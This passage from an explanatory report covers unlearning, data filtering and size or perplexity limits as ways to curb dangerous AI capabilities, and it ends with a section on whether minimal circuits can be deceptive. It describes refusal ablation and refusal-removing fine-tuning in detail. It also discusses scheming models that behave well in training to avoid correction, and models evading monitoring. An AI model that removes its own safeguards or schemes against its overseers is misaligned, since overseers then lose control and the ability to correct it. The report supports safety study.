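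Unlearning needs far fewer labelled examples than filtering, which requires a decision about every document in the training data. The examples used for unlearning amounted to less than 0.01 per cent of that data. However, distillation took as many training steps as building the original model.

### Starting from damaged weights

To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

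1. Unlearn the unwanted ability in the ordinary way.
2. Copy the unlearned model and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the wanted material.

The damage follows the formula

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random weight

The random weight is drawn as if for a new network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight is removed, and β scales the random weight. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the copy is an entirely new network. For example, if an old weight is 0.5, the random weight is −0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.17.

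Most of that change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds little. In the experiments, β also had much less effect than α, and shrinking the weights without noise still worked. The group lasso, which removed an unwanted skill from small parity networks, also shrinks weights, but it leaves alone the ones the wanted task needs. UNDO shrinks all the weights and uses retraining to rebuild what is useful.

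To measure the protection, Lee and colleagues compared performance on the unwanted task after relearning:

protection = (UNDO − unlearning alone) / (filtering − unlearning alone)

Here "filtering" means training a model without any of the unwanted material. If relearning brought the unlearned model back to 80 per cent accuracy, the filtered model to 20 per cent and the UNDO model to 35 per cent, the protection would be (35 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.75.

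A higher α gave more protection but required more training to repair the model. An α of 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably in the language experiment, but the arithmetic experiment required at least 0.55. At an α of 0.6, the repair used about 35 per cent of the original training data for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO gave as much protection as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. This compute is on top of what was used to train the original model, so UNDO saves money only for a developer who has already trained one.

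### A test on weapons knowledge

Korean and multiplication are easy to separate from English and addition. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They targeted the knowledge covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons.

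UNDO made both kinds of knowledge slower to return, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between protection and general knowledge, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage seen in the smaller experiments. Lee and colleagues used an α of only 0.25 because the model could not recover from heavier damage. The table shows the model's MMLU score after repair, with retention corrected for guessing.

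| α | MMLU score after repair | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The researchers think the repair fell short because the model was retrained too little. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the two trillion on which Gemma-2-2B was originally trained, and did not have the original data. A company with its own data and more computing power might do better. The language and arithmetic results support this possibility, but those models were much smaller and had simpler abilities to recover.

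The WMDP experiments also show why one relearning test is not enough. Lee and colleagues varied the training text, its format and the learning rate across their attacks, and in some they first shrank and disturbed the weights slightly. RepNoise, an earlier method, resisted other attacks fairly well but was much more vulnerable to these.

### Leaving the material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the more direct approach of filtering the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

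The filter used a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of training. The strict version removed every flagged document. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train the model.

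O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

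The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text.

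A perfectly filtered model automatically meets the strictest standard of removal, because such a model is the control in a relearning test. But teaching it the subject may still be fairly easy. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

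### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model lacks dangerous facts but can still use them if somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An AI agent that can search the web could find such text itself, although the researchers note that a person could use the same search tool without the model. Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped the models from using the summaries. But retraining the models on the subject and also putting the summary in the prompt defeated every defence the researchers tested.

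Filtering also does less to change a model's tendencies, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. A model needs no specialised facts to be abusive, whereas scientific knowledge, they suggest, is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge.

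The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review by an international group of experts, makes the same distinction and reports that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse unlearning, while filtering appears more robust. However, developers cannot easily be sure that they have found all the harmful material in a very large dataset, and removing it can make a model less useful. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming, which is useful for both legitimate work and cyberattacks.

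### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents but still learned some French, because a few of the documents quoted short French phrases. A filter that can only keep or remove whole documents must either let such fragments through or remove a lot of harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of their models while preserving knowledge of biology, as a harmless test of separating a dangerous subject from a useful, closely related one. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

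They measured the effect on how well the models predicted medical text:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to do equally well

Replacing the tokens left a 1.8-billion-parameter model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Restoring their medical ability also took about ten times as much retraining as it did for a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

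The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones. By contrast, some earlier work on toxic text had found that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to refuse requests about it properly.

By design, the models kept their knowledge of biology, which would make it easier for someone to teach them medicine. Similarly, if a developer filtered out weapons research but kept the science behind it, it would be easier for someone to teach the model about weapons.

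### Would a smaller network add protection?

Lee and colleagues always gave their student models the same architecture as the teachers, and O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models as large as the unfiltered one, so the protection in both cases did not come from making the network smaller. Pruning, by contrast, makes a network smaller but keeps old weights.

Developers often distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning first would add little to the cost. Distilling after unlearning could make a small model safer in a way that pruning does not, provided the small model starts from random weights. To save training, a developer might instead start from a pruned copy of the large model, as Dhoka and colleagues did when they used the original models' answers to repair their pruned ones. But the old weights may still hold the unwanted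 ability.

None of these studies measured whether a smaller student relearns an unwanted ability more slowly than a large one. Michaud and colleagues distilled Llama-3.1-8B into smaller models but tested them only on Python. A small network might need more text to learn a difficult subject, or might never learn it as well as a large one. But each training step takes less computation in a small network, so an attacker could run more steps. A smaller student might also lose more of the wanted abilities.

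The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering caused less of a slowdown in smaller models, partly because they learn little medicine even from unfiltered text, which leaves less for a filter to prevent. The result gives no reason to expect a removal to be stronger in a smaller model, though it does not mean that small filtered models know more medicine than large ones.

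A direct test would be to distil one unlearned teacher into students of several sizes and train an oracle at each size. If a small student relearned more slowly than a large one, but no more slowly than an oracle of its own size, the extra delay would come from small networks being harder to teach in general.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open models, with about three trillion parameters. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a model that anyone could download.

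Moonshot tested how well the released model and a similar version trained without these cuts could find and exploit software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the model's predecessor and a rival open model.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
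| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the score rose 47.7 points from K3 to the released model, compared with 57.2 without the cuts. So about five sixths of the improvement remained after the removal of the hacking material. Much of it probably came from the model getting better at programming and long tasks, as Moonshot intended.

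Filtering prevented much more in the biology and medicine experiments. One likely reason is that hacking is largely an application of programming skill, while the biology test required facts that appear in relatively few documents. Another is that K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training on top, presumably retained K3's hacking ability. K3 was already fairly good at hacking. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

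K3's relative weakness may have been a side effect of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so its models' outputs would have contained few examples to copy. If this explanation is right, a student model can fail to learn an ability that is missing from its teacher's outputs, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. But further training raised K3's score from 33.3 to 81 per cent, even without the hacking material.

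The comparison of 81 with 90.5 per cent applies to the model as released. Retraining it on the material Moonshot left out might close the remaining gap.

Even without such training, K3.1 Pro is a capable hacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic introduced in June, although neither completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach that level, so its release made a more capable hacking model available for anyone to download, even though some of its hacking ability had been filtered out.

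## Model size as a ceiling on dangerous capability

The main attraction of a size ceiling is its simplicity, since anyone who has a model's weights can count them in seconds. To filter training data, by contrast, a developer has to decide which documents teach a dangerous skill, and the reliability of a capability test depends on how well the testers bring the capability out. A rule against releasing any model with more than a trillion parameters would have prevented the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whatever Moonshot had put in its training data.

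Outsiders cannot count the weights of a closed model, and leading companies do not disclose the number. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimated the size of such models from how many questions about obscure facts they answered correctly, but the true size could be about a third of the estimate or three times it. A regulator would need access to a company's own files to enforce a size ceiling on its closed models.

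### Larger models in the same family

The theoretical case for a ceiling rests on a formula called a scaling law. It predicts a language model's loss, its average error in guessing the next token, from its size and the amount of training data:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E and the other constants by training many models. A DeepMind team trained over 400 for this purpose in 2022, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026). If a rule fixes N, a developer can shrink the last term by adding data, but the loss cannot fall below E + A/N^α. A ceiling on N therefore limits how well a model can predict text, unless better training methods change A or α.

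Loss is only distantly related to danger. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure danger more directly in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. They knew of no set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore multiplied two substitutes:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

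Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model gets right. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To keep any refusals from affecting the score, the researchers ignored what the model wrote and took whichever of the letters A to D it had given the highest probability. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, according to an automatic judge. A language model wrote the requests, which include 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks.

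The researchers tested each model as released and again after removing its refusals. One way to remove them was to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests with obliging answers. Another, called refusal ablation, requires no training. It compares the network's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts and takes the difference, a list of numbers r known as the refusal direction. It then changes every weight matrix W that adds to the residual stream:

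new W = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

This removes the part of each matrix's output that lies along r, so the network can no longer produce the signal that leads to a refusal. The table shows the results after ablation, with the two products calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates.

| Model | Biology accuracy | Biology compliance | Biology product | Cybersecurity product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
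| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

By this measure, larger models in both families are more dangerous once their refusals are removed. Testing the Qwen models as released would have suggested the opposite. The 1.5-billion-parameter version complied with 75 per cent of the biology requests and the 72-billion version with 21 per cent, so the product fell from 0.50 to 0.18.

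Multiplying accuracy by compliance exaggerates how much knowledge depends on size. Between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, biology accuracy rose by about a third and compliance by nearly a half, so more of the increase came from willingness to answer. Guessing also inflates the accuracy of the smallest models. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. The smallest Llama scores only ten points higher. Size has a clearer effect on the cybersecurity questions, where the accuracy of the Llama models as released rose from 0.36 at one billion parameters to 0.62 at 405 billion. This is more than a threefold increase after subtracting the 0.25 expected from guessing.

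Meta made the two smallest Llama models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the pruned models to imitate larger Llama models. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B, the one-billion-parameter model has a chance-corrected retention of 0.67 on the biology questions and 0.52 on the cybersecurity questions. Commercial pruning and retraining therefore left at least half of the measured knowledge in a model small enough to run on a phone.

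Comparing the Qwen and Llama families weakens the case for a size ceiling. Qwen2.5-32B answered 61 per cent of the cybersecurity questions correctly and Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 per cent, although the Qwen model is less than a twelfth of the size. In biology, Qwen2.5-1.5B matched a Llama model twice as large. A ceiling based on the Llama results would have been far too high for Qwen.

### How long a ceiling would hold

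Training methods keep improving, so the size needed for a given performance falls over time. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

density = size a reference model would need for the same performance / actual size

Xiao and colleagues define a model's density by comparing its size with that of a reference model that performs equally well. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density on five common tests doubled roughly every 3.3 months. They note that this rate depends on the tests and reference models chosen.

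If that pace continued, the time until an ability fits under a ceiling would be

months = 3.3 × log₂(size needed today / ceiling)

An example in Li's paper suggests a much slower pace. Li writes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general tests such as MMLU. A tenfold reduction in three years means density doubles about every 11 months. At Xiao and colleagues' rate, the reduction over three years would be more than a thousandfold. The table applies both rates to an ability that needs a trillion parameters today.

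| Ceiling | Time it would hold if density doubles every 3.3 months | Time it would hold if density doubles every 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 11 months | 3 years |
| 10 billion | 22 months | 6 years |
| 1 billion | 33 months | 9 years |

To keep excluding the same ability, a regulator would have to cut the ceiling every year to about a twelfth of its previous level at the faster rate, or to about half at the slower one. Each cut would also exclude useful models.

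Neither rate comes from tests of dangerous abilities, and both may overstate progress if developers trained newer models on questions similar to the test questions. The trend must also slow eventually, because a network cannot keep its abilities while shrinking indefinitely. The calculation can therefore roughly indicate how soon a ceiling would need revision, but not when a particular danger would arrive.

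### Knowledge stored per parameter

Factual knowledge may be an exception to this trend. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as what year a little-known museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist's research field is. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count.

Li then compared models of different ages, adjusting for size. If density for facts doubled about every 3.5 months, newer models should have gained 1.29 percentage points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Published scores on other tests show a similar contrast between knowledge and reasoning:

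| Test | What it mostly measures | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about advanced science | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 0.03 points |

Li's explanation is that a model can learn a general method for solving many problems, and better training can fit those methods into fewer weights. But a model cannot work out the year a museum opened from anything else it knows, so it must store the year. A limit on model size could therefore remain effective for a long time against a danger that required knowing many obscure facts.

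However, the facts behind one particular danger may take up little space. Experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, using invented facts, suggest that a well-trained language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A later estimate by Morris and colleagues is 3.6 bits. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and picking one year out of 500 takes about nine. At two bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold

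1 billion × 2 = 2 billion bits

O'Brien and colleagues drew the terms for their biology filter from 24,453 documents on the subject. Suppose that each contains 100 facts and that each fact takes 50 bits. The whole collection would then require

24,453 × 100 × 50 = 122 million bits

or about 6 per cent of the model's capacity. The figures of 100 and 50 are guesses, but the collection would still fit if it held ten times as much information.

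The storage required can also be estimated from the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology material. If a model's perplexity on this text is 10, recording each token exactly takes an average of log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits. Storing all of the text would take around a billion bits, half the capacity of a one-billion-parameter model.

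In practice the model also needs room for language and general skills, and training rarely reaches the theoretical capacity. Li cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a very large public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model might also store a set of facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan. Even so, a ceiling low enough to exclude one narrow body of knowledge would probably have to be well below a billion parameters, which would rule out even the language models that now run on phones.

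Limiting a model's size does more to keep it from picking up dangerous knowledge by chance from general text than to stop someone from teaching it that knowledge deliberately. A small general model will probably miss the rarest technical details, but a small model trained repeatedly on the right documents may learn them.

### What a parameter count misses

Specialised training can make up for small size. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, give an example from image segmentation, the task of marking out an object in a picture, which has military uses such as targeting. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a common test, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. They argue that regulators should consider the size and content of the training data as well as the model, because the data and model together determine what the model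 can do.

Language models show the same pattern. Tan and colleagues compared twelve models on a security test covering code, network traffic, system logs and the actions of AI agents. StarCore, a fairly small model fine-tuned for this task, scored highest, and models of intermediate size did best among the rest. They suggest that large models tend to correct the odd details that give an attack away. However, the models differ in much more than size. The theory is also only about recognising attacks, so it is no reason to think that large models are worse at carrying them out.

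Distillation also lets a small model benefit from what a larger one learned with its extra parameters. If a size ceiling applies only to released models, a developer can still train a large teacher privately and release a small student distilled from it.

Longer reasoning is another substitute for size. The computation a model uses for an answer is roughly proportional to its parameter count times the number of tokens it writes. A 10-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses about as much computation as a trillion-parameter model that answers in 100 tokens. Equal computation does not guarantee equal ability, but Song and Zheng found that extra attempts could make up for the loss of half a model's experts.

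Tools weaken the argument from stored facts, because a model with a search engine can look up details it doesn't remember. An agent can also run security software written by other people, which the ceiling would not count. A thousand agents running the same 10-billion-parameter model would each comply with a 10-billion-parameter ceiling, even though they can divide a task among themselves and check one another's work. Using many agents probably helps most with tasks such as looking for software flaws, where they can search different files at the same time and test what they find.

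A ceiling on the size of mixture-of-experts models could count all the parameters or only the active ones, which the model uses for any one token. Li found that, among these models, total size explained 67 per cent of the variation in factual knowledge and active size only 41 per cent. A ceiling on active parameters would therefore allow models with far more factual knowledge than one would expect from their active size. A ceiling on total parameters fits the evidence on knowledge better, but a developer could meet it by removing experts, which often does little harm to the skills the developer wants to keep.

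### Thresholds in policy

Governments have used size to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, a milder measure than banning large ones. Gupta and colleagues compared the definitions in use in 2024. An American executive order of October 2023 covered models with more than 10 billion parameters whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Union's AI Act used thresholds of 10²⁵ operations and a billion parameters. A California bill and a proposal by a group of US senators used computation alone. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

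Training computation covers more than a parameter count does. A common approximation is

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a small model trained on an enormous amount of text can exceed the threshold. But more efficient training lowers the computation needed for a given ability just as it lowers the size. In the estimates that Gupta and colleagues collected, GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations and Gemini 1.5 took 5 × 10²⁵, so neither reached the American figure. Many much stronger models have stayed below it since. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included models that had advanced the state of the art.

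Pruning also complicates limits based on training computation, because a pruned model gets most of its abilities from training done before pruning. By the formula above, DarwinLM's recovery training of a 4.6-billion-parameter Llama on 10 billion tokens took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/36,000 of the European threshold. A rule that counted only this last stage would exempt almost any pruned model, however much computation had gone into the original. If the rule also counted the original training, the pruned model would have the same status as the original.

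Distilled models are harder to regulate because the student's developer may have bought the teacher's answers through an ordinary interface, without knowing how much computation was used to train the teacher. Moonshot, for example, has been accused of training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. A rule that counted the teacher's computation would require the student's developer to admit using the teacher, and the teacher's developer to disclose how much computation went into it.

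### Limiting perplexity instead of size

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that does not depend on size. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a language model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should track how well their models do this. The measure is

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

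which is the loss that the scaling law predicts. It applies to the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A small model that predicts as well as a large one gets the same score, so progress in training methods would not make the limit obsolete in the way it would a size ceiling.

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet an agreed standard. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual for this measure, a model at that level is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely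 tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A limit on model size might have missed this change, because better data or methods can lower perplexity without adding parameters.

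But the same data show a serious weakness in the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which taught models to reason at length. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

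Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes in detail.

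First, pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards it for solving problems. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss, but on the index of overall capability that Kaplan uses, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

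Kaplan also warns that developers could cheat by changing the training in ways that worsen the official loss but leave the finished model just as capable. Pruning might be one such way, since Nema and colleagues' compressed models could keep nearly all their accuracy on standard tests despite somewhat higher perplexity. A developer could perhaps prune a model lightly before the official measurement, report the higher perplexity and lose very little capability.

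Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories held at a limit could use the time to find better ways of training (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

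The unit of measurement causes a more practical problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their average losses are 1.54 and 1.18, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but laboratories would still have to test their models on the same text. Publishing that text would let developers train on it, while keeping it secret would require somebody to run the tests on every company's unreleased models.

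Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would include the gains from reinforcement learning and are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent. But they are harder to apply in advance, because a developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins but has to finish the model before testing its capabilities.

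## Whether the smallest network is free of hidden aims

Size limits and pruning are usually meant to restrict what a model can do, but some researchers have hoped that pressure towards small size might also affect its aims. They worry about scheming, in which a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training only so that they will not change or replace it. Ordinary tests may miss this, because a scheming model and an honest one can behave identically until the schemer has a real chance to act. But scheming takes extra computation, so a network with no spare capacity might be unable to do it.

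### Christiano's question

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) made this hope more precise by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be what he calls a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates, such as AND and NOT, wired together without loops, and its size is the number of gates. A developer who searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past might find a daemon, a goal-directed system that predicts well only because good predictors survive the search. Under different conditions, the daemon might make false predictions that serve its own goal.

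Christiano suspected that the smallest network could not contain a daemon, a part with hidden aims. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in would need fewer gates, and it could never arrive at a different answer. The daemon must also do the predicting, so the part that does it should work as a smaller circuit on its own.

It is hard to prove that the smallest circuit is not a daemon, meaning a circuit with a hidden aim, partly because the term has no exact definition. The computation that makes predictions may also be entangled with the computation that serves the hidden aim, in the extreme case by cryptographic scrambling. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem, even if such a circuit exists. Pruning is an efficient procedure for shrinking networks, so even if the smallest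 circuit were always safe, pruning a network with a hidden aim might never reach it.

### Short programs, fast programs and small circuits

"Smallest" can refer to a program's length, its running time, or the size of a circuit. A program that adds a million numbers can be very short because it repeats one instruction, but it takes a million steps. A circuit for the same task has no loops, so it needs a separate adder for almost every number. A program that looks up its answers in a stored table can be very fast, but the table makes it long.

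| Measure | What it counts | Closest equivalent in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | Length of the code | Parameters, if the network reuses them many times |
| Fastest program | Steps taken to run | Computation per answer |
| Smallest circuit | Logic gates | Parameters, if the network uses each one once |
| Shallowest circuit | Gates on the longest path from input to output | Number of layers |

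A language model applies the same weights to every token, so it may use them thousands of times when it writes out long reasoning. Its parameter count is therefore more like the length of a program than the size of a circuit. Christiano thought the circuit question mattered little in itself because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour short descriptions.

Pruning neurons reduces the number of weights and the computation per token, and pruning layers also makes the network shallower. Removing experts shortens the network's description but hardly changes the computation per token, so it does little to remove extra reasoning.

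The choice of measure matters because the shortest programs may be the most dangerous. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the shortest program for a complex enough task is probably a powerful general optimiser with a very simple goal. Most simple goals differ from what the developers want, but many optimisers with such goals would still gain from performing well in training. Hubinger adds that this argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems. A deceptive optimiser must also spend time checking whether training is over, so selecting for speed or small circuits looked more promising.

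### How a smallest circuit could deceive

Hubinger then argues that small circuits offer no guarantee either. In the argument, a task is an environment that gives rewards, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy counts as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one situation.

1. Take a varied set of n tasks and consider the smallest circuit whose average reward over the set reaches some level B.
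2. Assume that this circuit works by learning. Given a task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it. This is plausible for tasks such as classifying an image on the basis of labelled examples, which people also solve with machine learning.
3. Assume that for at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
4. Merge all the tasks into one. Each run starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random with equal probability, and stays there.
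5. If V₁ to Vₙ are a circuit's expected rewards on the original tasks, its expected reward on the merged task is

(V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

This is the same average as in step 1, so the smallest circuit that reaches B on the merged task is the circuit from step 1.

6. The merged task includes the situation in which this circuit behaves deceptively. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

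Christiano's intuition fails here because the circuit constructs the deceptive policy while running, so the policy is not a fixed part that someone could cut out. Pressure for small size acts on the gates that do the searching, and the search that needs the fewest gates will select policies that are easy to find, whether or not they are small circuits themselves. In later work, Hubinger argues that these are likely to be policies with short descriptions, which brings back the danger of the shortest programs.

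A developer could avoid this problem if the smallest circuit's own search also looked only for smallest circuits. Hubinger calls the problem of ensuring this "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it open. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several failed attempts to solve it. One modelled the inner search as a machine that runs many programs in parallel and keeps starting new ones, but its behaviour was too discontinuous to be informative.

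### Objections to the argument

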